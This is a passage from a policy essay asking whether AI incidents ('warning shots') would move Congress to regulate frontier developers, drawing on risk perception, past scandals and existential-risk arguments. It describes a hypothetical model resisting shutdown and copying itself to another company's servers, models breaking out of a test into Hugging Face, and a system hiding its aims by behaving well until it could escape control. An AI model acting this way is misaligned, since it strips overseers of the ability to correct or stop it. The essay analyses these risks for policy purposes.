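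A scandal may create anger as well as release existing anger, provided that people have no strong loyalty to the company or to a party that defends it. This would reconcile the findings, but nobody has tested it. It would also make latent opinion harder to measure in advance, because a poll taken before the event would miss people who became angry only because of it.

Lee told Grossmann that if one pooled every scandal there has ever been, the average effect might not be very large or very positive. He described the book as a search for what is possible, unlike research on what is probable. A campaigner can learn from the book how to prepare for a scandal, but it gives no reason to expect that the next one will produce a law.

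## What size and kind of AI incident would shift the balance

Earlier cases give little reason to expect that a bigger AI disaster would lead to a stronger law, though it would get more attention. Many people who work on AI policy still expect policy to change after a "warning shot", meaning a serious AI incident that is small enough to recover from. Whether it does probably depends at least as much on the kind of incident as on its size.

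### Signal value

In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described the signal value of an accident, which is what people learn from it about future danger, as distinct from the harm it did. A train crash can kill dozens of people without alarming many others, because people understand railways and don't think the crash has revealed a new danger. But a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can alarm a whole country if people take it as a sign of worse to come.

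If a train crash kills 50 people and similar crashes happen every few years, nobody has reason to change their estimate of next year's railway deaths. But a virus that escapes from a laboratory can raise the number of deaths people expect even if it kills nobody. Suppose the escape leads them to raise their estimate of the yearly chance of a leak that would kill a million from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The deaths they expect from such leaks then rise from 100 a year to 1,000.

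Slovic found a rough pattern in how non-experts react to hazards. They want stricter regulation of hazards they dread, which tend to seem uncontrollable and possibly catastrophic. They also worry about hazards that are new, hard to observe and poorly understood. An AI system that acts against its developer's wishes has all these qualities, so people would probably take an incident of that kind as a warning of worse to come, even if it did little damage. Hardly anyone would see a fraudulent email written by a chatbot that way, because it looks like any other fraud.

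Three Mile Island was Slovic's main example of a small accident with enormous consequences. The alarm cost the nuclear industry a great deal, but Birkland found little effect on legislation. Signal value therefore explains public fear much better than it explains how Congress responds.

### Eight tests for a warning shot

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop companies from building AI systems more capable than people. In August 2026 its technical governance team published *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, which lists eight conditions for an event to bring about an effective response.

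- **Likely:** the event could plausibly happen.
- **Timely:** it happens early enough for governments to act on it.
- **Visceral:** it makes a strong impression.
- **Sudden:** people experience it as a single moment.
- **Unexpected:** it goes well beyond what people thought possible, so they can't dismiss it as bad luck.
- **Attributed to AI:** people believe AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
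- **Backlash:** it makes people hostile to further AI development, not keen to have more of it.
- **Response ready:** somebody has a worked-out proposal and is in a position to promote it.

Birkland's definition already includes suddenness, and the last test is close to Kingdon's policy window. Attribution and backlash are the useful additions. After the 1989 Alaska oil spill, the cause was obvious, and nobody worried that Congress would respond by making spills more likely. After an AI incident, people could misidentify the cause or respond in a way that makes further incidents more likely.

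MIRI roughly graded five kinds of event as pass, uncertain or fail on each of the first seven tests. It left out the eighth because that test depends on preparation rather than the event. The table summarizes its reasoning.

| Event | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| AI-aided pandemic | Visceral, sudden, unexpected | Attribution, backlash, perhaps timing |
| AI in military command | Armies already use it | Little for the public to see, gradual, no backlash |
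| Armed robots policing or fighting people | Visceral, fairly likely | Gradual, people may blame the robot's maker or the police, doubtful backlash |
| Much better software for drones | Could impress military experts | Armies would probably want more of it |
| AI-aided attack on infrastructure | Visceral, AI's role fairly easy to detect | People half expect it, and backlash may turn into demand for AI defences |

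A pandemic seems the strongest candidate, except that it would be hard to show that AI was involved. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million excess deaths, and people still dispute how it began. A virus designed with a chatbot's help might look no different from a natural one. The company running the chatbot could search its records, but it may keep only the conversations its safety filters flagged, and the filters presumably missed this one. A careful attacker would spread the work over several accounts or use a model that runs on a private computer.

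Two attacks on infrastructure show that an event is more visceral when it disrupts more people's daily lives, even if it is less technically impressive. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security business remember it. In 2021 a criminal gang locked the billing computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. This attack was technically far less impressive, and the gang never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company suspended operations, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved.

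Military cases mostly fail to shift the balance because the changes come in small steps. Ukraine reported nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first quarter of 2026, and that April its forces captured a position using only unmanned machines. Neither produced a worldwide reaction. Ukraine also credits robots with reducing its casualties, so people who see footage of them may want their own army to have them.

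MIRI concludes that there may never be a warning shot that produces an appropriate response, partly because the response it has in mind is a halt to the most advanced AI work. An event could fall short of that and still lead to a reporting requirement or outside audits. The conclusion also suits an organisation that wants governments to act now, though its points about attribution don't depend on that. A more serious weakness is that MIRI doesn't say how much each of its tests matters. In the historical cases, whether a bill was ready separated success from failure better than any other condition, and it is the one condition MIRI did not grade.

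### Five hypothetical incidents

No study has ranked AI incidents by their likely effect on policy, so the ranking below is the author's own judgement. It applies MIRI's tests and the historical cases to the bills before Congress in December 2026. The last column refers to binding federal rules on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models.

| Incident | Who would probably get the blame | Bill it would help most | Push towards rules on frontier developers |
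|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot contributes to the death of one child | The company that runs the chatbot | Child-safety bills such as KOSA | Small |
| A model breaks into a company's computers | The model's developer | FRONTIER Act, AI Kill Switch Act | Small to moderate |
| A city loses power for a week | The hackers, a foreign state or the utility | Security rules for utilities, or the Kill Switch Act if no person directed the attack | Moderate, and very dependent on the cause |
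| A terrorist uses a model to kill a thousand people | The terrorist, then the developer | A bill on screening DNA orders, then the FRONTIER Act | Large if AI's role becomes clear quickly |
| A model in ordinary use resists being shut down | The developer | AI Kill Switch Act, AI Risk Evaluation Act | Large if the public can see it happen |

**If a chatbot harmed one child,** the blame would be clear and the parents could testify, as parents did in 2025. The result would probably be more rules on chatbots for minors, which would do little to change how companies test their models for other dangers. It could even help the industry, because senators have discussed trading child-safety laws for limits on state regulation of AI. The wider problem is less visible than a single case. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal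 thoughts, but no one event among them would make the front page.

A break-in has already happened at Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot", according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). The incident had nearly everything needed to shift the balance except victims the public could picture. The same technical failure at a hospital, with cancelled operations and a lawsuit, would probably have moved Congress further.

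If AI were involved in a week-long blackout, the cause would matter more than the damage. The debate would be about China and the electricity grid if Chinese hackers had used an American model, but about the model's developer if the model had caused the blackout while pursuing a goal nobody gave it. If the outage cost 500,000 residents $100 a day each, the total would be $350 million, well above the $100 million in damage at which the Kill Switch Act starts to apply, provided lost income counts as damage. But the act covers a system's *unintended* conduct, so it might not apply if the model did what a hacker asked.

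**A thousand deaths** is the most harm on the ladder, but the easiest response would be to regulate a different industry. Congress could require companies that make DNA to order to check whether a customer is buying parts of a dangerous virus. The DNA industry supports such a requirement, but a bill to impose it had waited more than seven months in committee without a vote. Congress could pass it within weeks of an attack and feel that it had dealt with the problem. The screening would be worth having, but the AI model that had helped the terrorist would remain under the same rules as before.

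**Resisting shutdown.** A model managing deliveries for a supermarket chain might ignore an order to stop, copy itself to another company's servers and run for two days before engineers removed it. Even if nobody were hurt, the signal value would be very high, because the event would suggest that people might not be able to stop a more capable model. No hacker or foreign state would share the blame. The Kill Switch Act lists interference with a shutdown order as a covered incident, and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill that MIRI has welcomed, would have the government test advanced systems.

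This last case is weaker because the company would know about it first. It could announce a week later that engineers had fixed an unusual fault, and many officials would then remember the incident that way. The incident would be harder to play down if supermarket shelves were empty.

California's 2025 statute on frontier models, SB 53, already defines AI incidents by both size and kind. An incident meets its test for mass harm if it kills or badly injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The thousand deaths would meet that test, but the child's death and the break-in would fall far short. The statute also covers a model that uses deception to get round its developer's controls. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found this to be the only one of the statute's triggers that works without confirmed harm.

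The kind of incident can matter more than its size, as a rough calculation shows. The chance that an incident leads to a binding law is the chance that AI's role becomes clear while Congress is still paying attention, times the chance that people then mainly blame the developer, times the chance that Congress then passes the law. For the terrorist attack that kills a thousand people, one might guess 50, 50 and 60 per cent, which gives 15 per cent. For the resisted shutdown, guesses of 90, 90 and 30 per cent give about 24 per cent. If investigators could establish AI's role in the attack within days, the first guess would rise to 90 per cent and the attack's total to 27 per cent, higher than the shutdown's.

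These are guesses, and it would be hard to refute someone who halved or doubled any of them. The order of the last three incidents is especially uncertain. Nearly all the evidence is American, and much of it dates from a time when the parties agreed more. None of the older industries made a product that the White House considered essential to competition with China. The Democrats' control of Congress from January 2027 could change which bills are pending when an incident happens.

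### How a shock can fail

**Doubt over AI's role.** An attacker disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, and by August nobody had confirmed whether AI was involved. Such doubt helps a developer, whose lawyers can argue that the attacker would have succeeded without the model. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an essay by the campaigner Holly Elmore, predicts that most candidate events will leave only "a confused mess". A death that might be connected to a chatbot could start a national discussion about end-of-life care. Even with the company's own files, DuPont's opponents needed years of epidemiology to show which diseases PFOA could cause.

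A divided press makes this worse. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether people who get their news from entirely different sources can still take the same warning from an event. Americans could not agree on why FTX collapsed, even though the culprit was in court.

People stop reacting to things that keep happening. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2012) observes that even the most dramatic safety warnings stop provoking outrage once they are familiar. He gives the example of teenage drivers, who are most dangerous a year or so after their first lesson, when they are still unskilled but no longer afraid. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* measured Google searches for 18 hurricanes and found significantly less interest in storms during and after COVID-19 than in storms before it. Six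 storms in each period is a small sample, and storms differ in strength and in where they land. The paper's explanation is that floods of information and political division have dulled people's reactions, which would apply to AI incidents too.

This seems to contradict the evidence that several similar events open policy windows more often than one does. The difference may be whether the later events are surprising. Many in Washington had decided that Enron was an exception until WorldCom changed their minds. A fifth AI model escaping from a test environment would not surprise people who had followed the first four. Repetition probably helps when each incident is worse than the last or disproves a reassurance that officials or companies have just given. Otherwise people get used to the incidents, as they have to data breach notices.

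If a hostile country uses AI in an attack, people will blame that country. The attack would probably come during a wider crisis, when few politicians would want to slow American companies down. Anthropic's 2025 disclosure of Chinese espionage did not visibly slow the effort to override U.S. state AI laws. Anger at a foreign country can still produce binding law, as the progress of the chip-export bills after the Nvidia scandal showed, but those bills restrict what companies sell to China, not what they build at home.

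**Buying more AI.** The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. It harmed nobody, but it greatly alarmed Americans because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a bomb. The United States responded by speeding up the space race. Within a year Congress had created the space agency NASA and begun paying for more science education, and by 1966 NASA was spending more than 4 per cent of the federal budget.

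An AI disaster could work the same way. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for halting the most advanced AI work, describes a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. AI companies then say that the real danger was bad people all along, and that they must hurry to build AI for pandemic defence. Anthropic made a milder argument when it disclosed the Chinese campaign, saying that the abilities the hackers had used in its model were also crucial to defenders. This may be true, and more spending on defence may be a sensible part of the response, but it is a failure if it replaces rules on the models that made the attack possible.

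### Should anyone rely on a wake-up call?

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, thinks that campaigners of every kind count too much on a future shock to make their proposals popular. His comparison is with France in the 1930s, which saw the German threat but prepared the wrong defence. It strengthened the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along the border, and in 1940 the German army went round it through the Ardennes.

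He argues that useful shocks may never come. Good safeguards will stop casual troublemakers, so the first serious misuse may be the work of a determined group and far too large to serve only as a warning. Near misses rarely make national news. Even Gomez and colleagues' procedure, which includes a step for catching near misses, discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Job losses may come as slightly fewer vacancies each year, with no single month bad enough to make headlines.

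Leicht also thinks people may miss a shock, because a policy window opens when the harm occurs and investigators find the cause much later. After a cyberattack, governments would regulate the victims' firewalls long before anyone established what the hackers' AI had contributed. The shock may also raise the wrong issue, since a faked video that moves the stock market could get more attention than a near disaster in a laboratory. He believes the first big event matters most, because politicians then choose sides and commit to drafts that later events will hardly change.

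The midterm elections give him some support. Data centres were the first AI issue on which large numbers of Americans voted, and Congress acted on electricity costs before it acted on frontier models. But the WorldCom scandal, which came after Enron, produced a much stricter law than Enron alone would have. Sarbanes's bill would have failed if the first scandal had fixed everyone's position.

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international relations, has the best reply to Leicht's pessimism: the result of a shock depends on what people have prepared. It examined which disasters led to international agreements and identified five conditions: an existing institution with the right expertise, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments whose interests align, and a ready solution.

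The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in April 1986, and governments agreed on two binding treaties on nuclear accidents within five months. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Scientists first warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, but the industry resisted regulation for a decade. When researchers reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, the United Nations already had a negotiating framework and DuPont had profitable substitutes. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which phased the chemicals out.

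Three Mile Island produced no treaty, but it led American power companies to set up a body in which plants inspected one another. After Chernobyl the industry copied the idea worldwide. So a first shock that achieves less than hoped can still prepare the response to a second one, the opposite of what Leicht expects.

Preparation is not enough by itself. The atomic energy agency still existed in 2011, when the Fukushima disaster in Japan received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments agreed only to a non-binding plan. The cases are also famous and were chosen after their outcomes were known, and *The Option Space* calls its conditions a rough map, not a predictive model.

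Leicht also supports preparation. He wants faster ways of identifying AI's part in an attack, and alliances with unions and others whose issue might come up first. Attribution is the easier of the two to improve before an incident. Congress could require developers to keep usage records long enough to help investigators, and could give a standing body the right to see them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes a framework for tracking signs that people are losing control of AI systems and reporting them to policymakers. The wording of proposals also needs attention in advance. A model resisting shutdown would help the Kill Switch Act more than any other bill, but in December 2026 the bill's exemption for tests could still have excluded the setting where such a model is most likely to appear first.

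## Whether catastrophic risks leave room to learn from a first disaster

Preparing to respond to a first disaster makes sense only if humanity survives it and remains in control, as it did after thalidomide, the oil spills and the 2008 financial crash. Some researchers argue that in the worst AI failures, humanity would die out or lose control.

1. Binding rules on an industry have usually followed harm that people could see.
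2. Harm can lead to rules only if enough people and institutions survive it and have time to act before something worse happens.
3. Some failures of advanced AI would leave no survivors, or no time.
4. No smaller failure of the same kind will come first and lead to the rules.

If all four steps are true, the rules against those failures will come too late. Hardly anyone disputes the need for survivors, and the American cases since 1962 support the claim that rules usually follow harm. People who make the argument often don't state the fourth step, but the conclusion depends on it, and critics have more reason to doubt it than the other three.

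### No second attempt

*Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sorts dangers by how many people they threaten and whether those people could recover. A stolen car harms one person, who gets over it, while genocide destroys one people for good. The thinning of the ozone layer threatened everyone, but people could survive it. An existential risk threatens everyone and allows no recovery, because it would either end intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what that life could become. Bostrom argued that our habits for handling danger come from disasters that have happened many times, such as car accidents, epidemics and earthquakes. He thought that for existential risks it would not work to "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience".

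Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) makes the same point and opens with a near miss. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American warship dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The crew had no radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. The captain ordered them to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On any of the group's three other submarines, their agreement would have been enough to launch it, but B-59 happened to be carrying the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused.

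The American public did not learn of this for decades. Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes near misses, but nobody can respond to one that stays secret. The wider crisis, which the whole world had followed, led the United States and the Soviet Union to set up a direct line between their capitals and sign a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere within a year. People can evidently learn from a near miss if they hear about it.

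Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, applies the argument to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. He thinks people might manage it with a hundred years and the unlimited retries that science usually gets. He points out that most neural networks once used an S-shaped function called a sigmoid to set how strongly each artificial neuron responded. A simpler function, the ReLU, works better, but researchers took decades to discover it, test it and spread the word. Yudkowsky expects people to be relying on the equivalent of sigmoids on what he calls the "first critical try".

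### Dangers that nobody has lived through

Jonathan Wiener, a Duke University law professor and an editor of *Policy Shock*, calls the neglect of rare catastrophes "the tragedy of the uncommons", also the title of his 2016 article. In the better-known tragedy of the commons, people overuse a shared resource, such as a fishery, and may learn from the damage to cooperate. A catastrophe that can happen only once gives them nothing to learn from. In *Risk and Regulatory Policy* (2010), a set of slides for a conference on regulation, Wiener listed several reasons why governments neglect such dangers.

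- No earlier crisis brings the danger to mind, so the public does not demand action.
- Very large numbers of deaths numb people, whose concern does not grow in proportion.
- Politicians and companies get no reward in the near term for preventing something that may never happen.
- The threat of punishment loses its force, because the institution at fault may not survive to be punished, or may expect a bailout.

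The last reason matters for AI because lawsuits were so important in the PFAS and Meta cases. A company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion in court, so its shareholders have no more reason to fear a $10 trillion disaster than a $100 billion one.

The public usually worries more than experts do about a danger that has been in the news. But Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about dangers without a precedent. Engagious' focus groups partly fit this pattern, since a real break-in persuaded conservatives more than executives' forecasts did.

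Olson's arithmetic also changes when the risk is catastrophic. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, a rule that cut everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $10,000 to each member of the public, compared with $5 in the earlier example. The firms' executives would benefit too, and so would legislators, whose own lives rarely depend on whether a bill passes. Most people would still leave the campaigning to others. Bostrom makes a similar point about countries and markets when he calls reductions in existential risk global public goods.

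Ord thinks that even disasters we survive can happen too rarely to teach us much. In Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), he said that trial and error works only while people still feel the pain of the last error, which may be for a couple of election cycles. He did not regard COVID-19 as an existential threat, but governments had failed to prepare for it even though experts had predicted something like it. Coffee found that the pain of financial crashes also fades, and that the industry speeds this up.

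But the impossibility of learning from a catastrophe could justify too many precautions, since it applies to every imaginable doomsday. Wiener warns that there are more scenarios at lower probabilities, and that preventing one catastrophe may make another more likely. According to *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary of a lecture he gave there, he thinks the inability to learn from experience is a better reason to act early than uncertainty is. Choosing which dangers to act on still requires evidence other than the disaster itself.

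Some dangers can be checked against natural events. Physicists have worried that particle accelerators might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Bostrom reports a reassuring reply that cosmic rays have been colliding at much higher energies throughout the planet's history. AI more capable than people has no natural equivalent that anyone could check.

### What survivors can infer from surviving

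*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which is mainly about natural disasters, describes a possible flaw in taking reassurance from the past. Survivors' own history can't include a disaster that killed everyone, so their records may make such disasters look rarer than they are.

Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a giant volcanic eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a million years and that humanity has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, the eruption would happen on 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. Geologists on the 550 inhabited planets would find traces of an eruption on only 50. From those records, they would estimate the chance of an eruption at 9 per cent, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that estimates based on history deserve no confidence at all for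 an event that nobody could survive.

Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this leaves out half of the evidence, because the survival of a planet's inhabitants is a sign that eruptions are rare. Suppose geologists find traces of one eruption in eleven periods of a million years each. If the true chance of an eruption were one half per period, only about 1 planet in 700 would still have inhabitants after eleven periods, compared with about 4 in 10 if the chance were one in eleven.

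The two effects cancel out. If the true chance is one half, the probability of an eruption in that one period and none in the other ten is 0.5^11, or about 1 in 2,000. If the true chance is one in eleven, it is about 1 in 29. Multiplying both by the same 10 per cent chance of surviving the eruption doesn't change their ratio, so the record favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1, just as it would if we were estimating the bias of a coin.

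Thomas seems to be right, at least when the record is long and the danger stays constant, but with AI the record is short and the danger is changing. Even for nuclear weapons, 77 years have passed since the Soviet Union's first test without a nuclear war between major powers. If the chance of one had been 1 per cent every year, the probability of avoiding one for all 77 years would have been 46 per cent, so this record can't rule out a risk of that size. AI models that can break into other companies' computers have existed for a much shorter time.

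### The chance that the first disaster is also the last

A simple model shows what the argument's fourth step depends on. It is only an illustration, because nobody has the data to fit it to AI. Catastrophes tend to have "fat-tailed" distributions, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, put it. They are rare, but when one happens it may be far larger than anything before it. A power law is a common way to describe this. If m is the smallest harm we count, the chance that a disaster does more harm than x is

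P(harm > x) = (m/x)^a

where a lower exponent a means that a larger share of disasters are enormous.

Let T be the harm needed to get a political response and X the harm from which nobody recovers. If the harm from disasters follows a Pareto distribution with tail exponent a, the chance that the first disaster above T is also above X is (T/X)^a. If 800 deaths would force Congress to act and X is the death of all 8 billion people, T/X is one in ten million.

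| Exponent a | Disasters of a given size or more that are at least ten times that size | Chance that the first disaster above T is unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.03% |
| 0.25 | 56% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 20% |

With an exponent of 0.5, there would almost certainly be warning disasters before the last one, more than 3,000 on average. If the exponent were 0.1, the first disaster would have a one-in-five chance of also being the last.

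The table assumes that one warning is enough, but past disasters give little reason to expect that. Suppose one warning in four leads to a law that prevents anything worse. With an exponent of 0.1, about 4 of every 20 disasters above T would be unrecoverable and 16 would be warnings, 4 of which would lead to the law. An unrecoverable disaster would then be as likely as the law to come first. With an exponent of 0.5, the chance of an unrecoverable disaster coming first would still be only about 1 in 800.

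A single fixed exponent is probably too pessimistic for the early years and could be too optimistic later. Weak AI systems can do only limited damage, so the first incidents will tend to be small. As systems become more capable, larger disasters become possible, and a record of small ones becomes a worse guide to future harm.

AI might cause many small incidents and then a complete loss of control, with almost nothing of intermediate size. An epidemic, by contrast, has to kill a thousand people before it can kill a million, which gives people some time to notice. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* connects the phrase to the first time, if it ever comes, that AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. A system that wanted to escape human control but expected to fail would do best to behave well until then, and from the outside it would look like a system without that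 aim.

Suppose we add this to the model by assuming that 99 of every 100 disasters above T follow the curve with an exponent of 0.5 and the other one is a takeover. The chance that the first disaster is unrecoverable then rises from 0.03 per cent to about 1 per cent. The 1 per cent is made up, and the true figure might be zero, but researchers couldn't settle the question by collecting more small incidents, because the data would fit the smooth curve however likely a takeover was.

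### Seventeen months

Even if everybody survives the first AI disaster, there may not be enough time to learn from it. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill. Tankers changed very little in that time, but AI models change faster. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, judging length by how long the task takes a skilled person.

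Estimates of how quickly this length doubles vary, but four months is a reasonable middle figure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives an average of about 7 months for 2019–2025 but 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the estimated lengths for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time.

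| Time to double | Doublings in 17 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.4 | 5 times |
| 4 months | 4.25 | 19 times |
| 89 days | 5.8 | 56 times |

If the best model at the time of a disaster could do tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, the best model when the law passed could do tasks that take about 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks. Agencies would then have to write the detailed rules. The Interior Department finished its main rule on well control six years after Deepwater Horizon. Six years at this rate would be 18 doublings, or growth of about 260,000 times, which is mainly a reason not to extend the trend that far. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model's danger also does not grow in proportion to the length of the tasks it can do.

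Legislators can reduce the problem by writing laws that don't depend on what a particular model can do. The 1962 drug law still works for kinds of medicine that nobody had thought of when Congress passed it. A government can also act quickly if it already has the power, as the Interior Department did after the Santa Barbara blowout. The AI Kill Switch Act would create such a power, but it would help only if Congress passed it before an incident.

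### Learning before the critical try

The most direct objections have been to the fourth step of the argument, that no smaller failure will come first for people to learn from. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who complains that Yudkowsky confuses two claims. Christiano accepts that people have to succeed on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. The commenter thought this criticism was unfair to the post, though perhaps not to everything Yudkowsky had written.

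Astronauts landed on the Moon at the first attempt, but two months earlier Apollo 10 had rehearsed by flying a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. The rehearsal was informative partly because gravity near the Moon was the same for both crews. Tests of weaker AI systems may reveal less about a stronger one, because a system that could take over would be in a situation no earlier system had been in, and it might be able to detect this.

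The incidents of 2026 support Christiano's view better than the view that nothing can be learned. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face went outside the limits of a test while they were still too weak to get away with it, and people found out. If systems generally misbehave before they can do so successfully, researchers will have many failures to study. However, researchers may respond by training the models until the visible misbehaviour stops, which could happen either because the models have become safe or because they have become harder to catch.

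The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a broader reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that a hospital or an army would not give a system important decisions until it had proved reliable on less important ones, where a system that misread its instructions would fail. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from many kinds of failure, and they warn that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence could also do harm.

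Their account fits the record of medicine and aviation well, and the July break-in less well, because OpenAI was still testing the models. Declining to buy a model doesn't protect a hospital if the model can get out of the developer's computers. But the break-in did so little harm that officials had time to learn from it.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that change will be gradual, society will have time to learn from its mistakes and regulators will have better evidence, but they will also face stronger opponents, as they did with PFOA. *Social Control of Technological Risks* summarises the technology scholar David Collingridge's description of this problem. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's harms to regulate it well. By the time they do, many people depend on it and have an interest in keeping it as it is.

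### Rules made on a forecast

Governments do sometimes act before anyone has been hurt. NASA quarantined the first astronauts to return from the Moon in case they had brought back microbes, a danger on Wiener's list of possible "uncommons". In 1967 governments agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, before anyone had done so. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the large asteroids that pass near the Earth. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what single bombs could do, but the governments that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 could only forecast what a war between two nuclear powers would do.

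Few companies stood to lose money from these measures, so the measures are weak evidence that forecasts can overcome opposition from a rich industry. They also show how hard it is to judge a precaution that is never tested. The Apollo 11 quarantine would probably have failed if there had been anything to contain, because a diver opened the capsule's hatch in the Pacific after splashdown.

AI provides better examples of rules that did not need a disaster. The limits on chip sales to China stem mainly from fear of how its armed forces might use the chips, and California passed its 2025 law on frontier models without waiting for a catastrophe. The chip limits cost Nvidia a great deal of business, whereas California's law mostly requires companies to publish plans and report incidents. So far, forecasts about AI models themselves have led to disclosure requirements but not to limits.

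### Harms that produce no event

A slow loss could be as permanent as a sudden one, with no first disaster to learn from. Bostrom called such outcomes "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation survives but gradually and permanently loses nearly everything people value. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes one version. Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over those roles one at a time, each step may be reasonable and popular, but people may end up with little influence over institutions that no longer need them.

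If AI systems took over 3 per cent of the decisions that people still made each year, people would lose half of their decisions in 23 years, about the time between Bilott's letter about PFOA and a limit on it in drinking water. No single year's loss would make headlines. This harm would meet almost none of the criteria for a warning shot, since it would be neither sudden nor visceral, and many people would welcome it.

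Slow harms sometimes lead to rules without a disaster. Smoking had been killing Americans for decades when the Surgeon General published a report on it in January 1964, and Congress required a warning on cigarette packets 18 months later. The report gave the public and officials the same news on the same day, much as an accident would have. In return, tobacco companies got several years in which regulators could not require warnings in advertisements. The data-centre votes of November 2026 also took place without a disaster, but they were about something voters could see.

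People can't see a loss of influence the way they can see a disaster, so someone would have to measure it and publish the result, for instance by counting how many hiring, lending or benefit decisions a person can still overrule. If the loss went far enough, even a good measurement might come too late. The companies that reformed after a scandal did so because customers could leave, juries could award damages and legislators feared losing their seats. A public that had lost those powers couldn't act on the measurement.
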